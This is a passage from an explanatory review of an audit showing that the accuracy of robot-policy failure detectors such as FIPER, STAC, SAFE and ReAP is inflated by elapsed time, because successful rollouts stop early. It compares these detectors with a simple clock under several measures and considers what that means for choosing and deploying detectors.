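FIPER combines a novelty score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Li and colleagues ran the official FIPER code on the rollouts that Römer and colleagues released, and got results within 0.05 of the published ones on all five tasks. The table also shows time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Length-only ceiling | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
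|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its lead was clear for sorting and PushT, but the two real-robot tasks, rope folding and chair pushing, had only 20 test rollouts each.

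On stacking, the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold was set later than the end of every test rollout. A simpler clock, set to raise an alarm at the time by which 95% of successful calibration rollouts had ended, would have caught 99% of the failures and flagged 3.5% of the successes.

On PushT, both FIPER and the clock caught nearly every failure, but FIPER flagged 56% of successes and the clock 6%. About four-fifths of FIPER's correct alarms came before the step by which 95% of successful calibration rollouts had ended, which suggests that it wasn't just flagging rollouts that outlasted the successful ones. Its problem on this task was that it raised too many early false alarms.

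In chair pushing, by contrast, 70% of FIPER's correct alarms came after that point, although this figure is based on only ten failures. The high percentage is consistent with the fact that FIPER's scores act as running totals in this task.

### Giving less credit for late alarms

The clock never clearly beat FIPER on time-weighted accuracy, and it did clearly worse on stacking and rope folding. A clock has to wait until most successes have ended, and by then an alarm gets little credit. In the example with a 48-step limit, an alarm at step 30 gets about 0.38 for each failure instead of 1, which lowers the score from 0.95 to about 0.64.

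This protection is only partial. A clock with the best possible alarm time would have a time-weighted accuracy of 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER's scores, although finding that time requires knowing the lengths of the test rollouts. FIPER's time-weighted scores on the simulated tasks are also not very high, given that a detector scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the first step or never raises one.

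FIPER's scores may also be slightly inflated, because Römer and colleagues chose its settings on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on half the rollouts and tested on the other half, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average, and by 0.153 for rope folding.

*PREFAIL* (2026) uses a stricter measure for tasks where a robot lifts and places objects. A correct prediction counts as an error if it comes after the last moment when stopping the robot could still help. Someone must determine that moment for each failure, whereas time-weighted accuracy needs only the alarm time.

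### Comparing rollouts at the same step

A more direct way to remove the clock's advantage is to pick a fixed step, keep only the rollouts still running at that step, and check which ones have already triggered an alarm. The clock makes the same prediction for all of them, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 for sorting, 0.601 for stacking, 0.533 for PushT and 0.669 for rope folding. Only the sorting and stacking results were clearly above chance. Too few successful rollouts of the chair task were still running for a comparison. FIPER's novelty score alone did slightly better than the full system on sorting (0.575) and stacking (0.650), although it had done worse over whole rollouts.

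Many failures may not have begun by then, so these low figures don't mean that FIPER is useless. Its accuracy on sorting rose to 0.634 by the halfway point, but on PushT it was no better than chance at a quarter, half or three-quarters of the maximum length.

The choice of measure can also change which detector looks best. On the sorting task, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, both over whole rollouts and at the quarter mark. Between the two rankings, 14 of the 15 pairs switched order. When the clock is excluded, the reversal is uncertain.

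They also tested whether this matters for someone choosing a detector. They picked the best detector on half of the sorting rollouts and measured its quarter-mark accuracy on the other half. Choosing by quarter-mark accuracy instead of whole-rollout accuracy raised that measured accuracy by 0.045. But SAFE's simpler remedy, cutting all rollouts to the length of the shortest one, led to the same choices, so the fixed-step comparison had no advantage in this example.

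### Sentinel, SAFE and 25 sets of rollouts

Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 released sets of rollouts (5 from FIPER, 17 from Sentinel and 3 from SAFE). The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the time limit. The 21 sets aren't independent evidence of how common the problem is, since 13 are versions of PushT from Sentinel, and FIPER and Sentinel may have used the same chair-pushing rollouts.

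STAC, Sentinel's measure of whether successive plans agree, is a running total, so it grows with time. Under the same rule, elapsed time alone had a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00 across ten versions of PushT, and no version of STAC clearly beat it. At the quarter mark, STAC's accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.63.

This supports the suspicion that rollout length explains much of STAC's high original accuracy on this task. On the real chair-pushing task, STAC scored between 0.75 and 0.85, the clock 0.90 and the vision-language model GPT-4o 0.95. There were only ten successes and ten failures, so the last two scores are too close to rank.

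Li and colleagues examined SAFE's rollouts and some simple scores that need no training, but they did not rerun its trained predictors. In the released LIBERO-10 rollouts of the policy π0-FAST, elapsed time alone had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 over whole rollouts. One simple score, based on the policy's least confident output token, fell from 0.88 to 0.63 when they cut the rollouts to the shortest length. SAFE had made the same cut for its own ROC-AUC results, so those don't include the full effect of elapsed time.

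The cut does not stop a predictor from scoring well by recognizing the task. A clock gives every rollout of the same task an equal score after the cut, but its ROC-AUC across all tasks was still 0.587, because tasks differ in shortest length and failure rate. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.843. SAFE's two predictors scored 0.901 and 0.930 on seen tasks with the same policy, so recognizing the task could account for a large part of those scores. This is less of a concern on unseen tasks, where the predictors could not have learned the failure rate in training.

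SAFE's main real-robot test avoids both shortcuts because every rollout of a task had the same length and each task had equal numbers of successes and failures. This probably makes its scores a better guide to what the predictor can do than the higher scores from simulation.

### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the effect of stopping at success, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new rollouts of the policy GR00T N1.7 on four simulated tasks. They let every rollout continue to the time limit and scored the clock twice on the same recordings. The full rollouts all had the same length within a task, so the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut each successful rollout at the moment of success, the clock flagged every failure and 7% of successes, and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.965.

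Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result is nearly guaranteed. Every failed run lasts until the limit, and the clock's threshold is the 95th percentile of successful run lengths, so the clock must score well as long as successful runs end before the limit. The test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it raises any real detector's score.

A novelty score on the same rollouts measured how far the camera images were from those in successful rollouts. When rollouts stopped at success, its ROC-AUC was 0.905, below the clock's 1.000. Among rollouts still running at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the time limit, it was 0.731, 0.759 and 0.682, while the clock was at chance. The novelty score evidently contained information beyond elapsed time, even though the usual measure ranked it below the clock.

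### How much the camera adds

Li and colleagues then asked whether such a novelty score improves a failure predictor that already uses the task, the elapsed time, the robot's joint positions and movements, and its past actions. They trained one classifier with the novelty score and one without it, and fixed both before collecting new rollouts.

The first test, with 416 rollouts, didn't produce a valid result because only four successful rollouts of one task were still running at the quarter mark, and the plan required five. A second test used 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, one with a carrot and one with a spoon. At the quarter mark, the novelty score raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.7717 to 0.7752. The gain of 0.0035 is statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), but far below the 0.02 that Li and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a useful improvement.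 The score slightly improved predictions for the spoon task and slightly worsened them for the carrot task.

This is evidence about only one visual signal. The classifier received a single number from the images, and a network trained on failures might extract much more. The robot's actions also come from a policy that sees the images, so they already carry some visual information. Both tasks were familiar to the classifiers, and a novelty score should help least on familiar tasks.

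### Designs that reward waiting

Running totals such as SAFE-MLP's show the effect of elapsed time most clearly, because they can only rise. An untrained network that output 0.5 for every embedding would have a total of t/2 after t steps, which depends only on elapsed time. That total would perfectly separate successes from failures on the complete LIBERO-10 rollouts.

Cutting the rollouts short, as Gu and colleagues did, removes this advantage, but the test then covers only the beginning of each one. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout is 16% to 24% of the maximum length, so cutting the others to match would leave out any failure that begins later.

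ReAP is prone to this problem because its training target rises steadily over a failed rollout. If training successes end early, the later training images all come from failures and have high targets. A network can then do well by recognizing what a scene looks like late in an attempt. Liu, Qing and colleagues chose the target because the early images of a failed rollout often look normal. They found that it worked better for both ReAP and SAFE than labeling every image of a failed rollout as a failure, and they trained SAFE on it in their comparison.

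ReAP also limits the benefit of waiting by using time-weighted accuracy as its main measure and, like SAFE, thresholds that vary with time. Time-varying thresholds don't fully solve the problem, because after the longest calibration rollout ends, there are no scores from successful rollouts to compare with. In Li and colleagues' audit, the clock with such a threshold raised its alarm at exactly that point.

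Elapsed time probably isn't the main trigger for ReAP's alarms. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its average alarm came about a third of the way through the failed rollouts, even with missed failures counted as alarms at the very end. This seems too early for a detector that only flags rollouts still running after successful ones have finished, though the score could still partly reflect elapsed time.

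### Elapsed time as legitimate evidence

Li and colleagues accept elapsed time as legitimate evidence of failure. If an attempt has taken twice as long as usual, something has probably gone wrong, and a timeout takes almost no computation. But they object to crediting a detector's cameras or internal features for accuracy that a timeout could provide.

But setting a timeout requires knowing how long the task normally takes, so a threshold from one task may be useless on a longer one. Timeouts also tend to raise the alarm late. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied the accuracy and usefulness of alarms, including a simple timeout, by restoring saved simulator states and trying different responses.

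All 262 failures in the simulated rollouts ended at the 220-step time limit, and a step counter had a ROC-AUC of 1.000 on every data split tested. Another monitor counted the steps since the gripper last made noticeable progress. Its ROC-AUC was 0.979 over whole rollouts but only 0.637 over the early part of each task. These results agree with those of Li and colleagues, who used different policies and a different monitor.

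Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated the cost of stopping the robot at each alarm, resetting the scene and trying again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. With OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on tasks with altered conditions, the progress monitor raised the cost per completed task by 0.084 compared with never stopping early. A timeout at step 168 did better, raising it by only 0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

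Much of the monitor's extra cost comes from false alarms. The policy failed in only about 14% of rollouts, so most of the attempts that an alarm could interrupt would have succeeded. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% to be worth using, and the progress monitor's rate was 7%. The 3% limit depends on the assumed costs and would be higher if a failure could break something.

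A timeout at step 168 also comes too late to rescue most attempts. Only 14 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures included a tested state from which the policy had an estimated success chance of at least 50% if it continued. The last such state came at a median of step 44. A scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, opened its gripper if necessary and pulled back, raised the number to 33 failures and the median to step 64. To save these attempts, a detector would need evidence of trouble long before the elapsed time suggested failure.

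### What the audit leaves open about novelty

Long rollouts can help both failure predictors and novelty detectors. A failure predictor can learn that scenes typical of late steps usually come from failed rollouts. A novelty detector may flag those scenes as unfamiliar because no successful rollout lasted that long.

The audit does not show whether methods that learn from failures benefit more from elapsed time than methods that learn without them. FIPER and STAC learn without failures, and Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained predictors, so they never compared the two approaches on the same rollouts with the advantage from elapsed time removed. Their closest test added a novelty score to a failure predictor, but it used familiar tasks and did not evaluate the novelty score alone.
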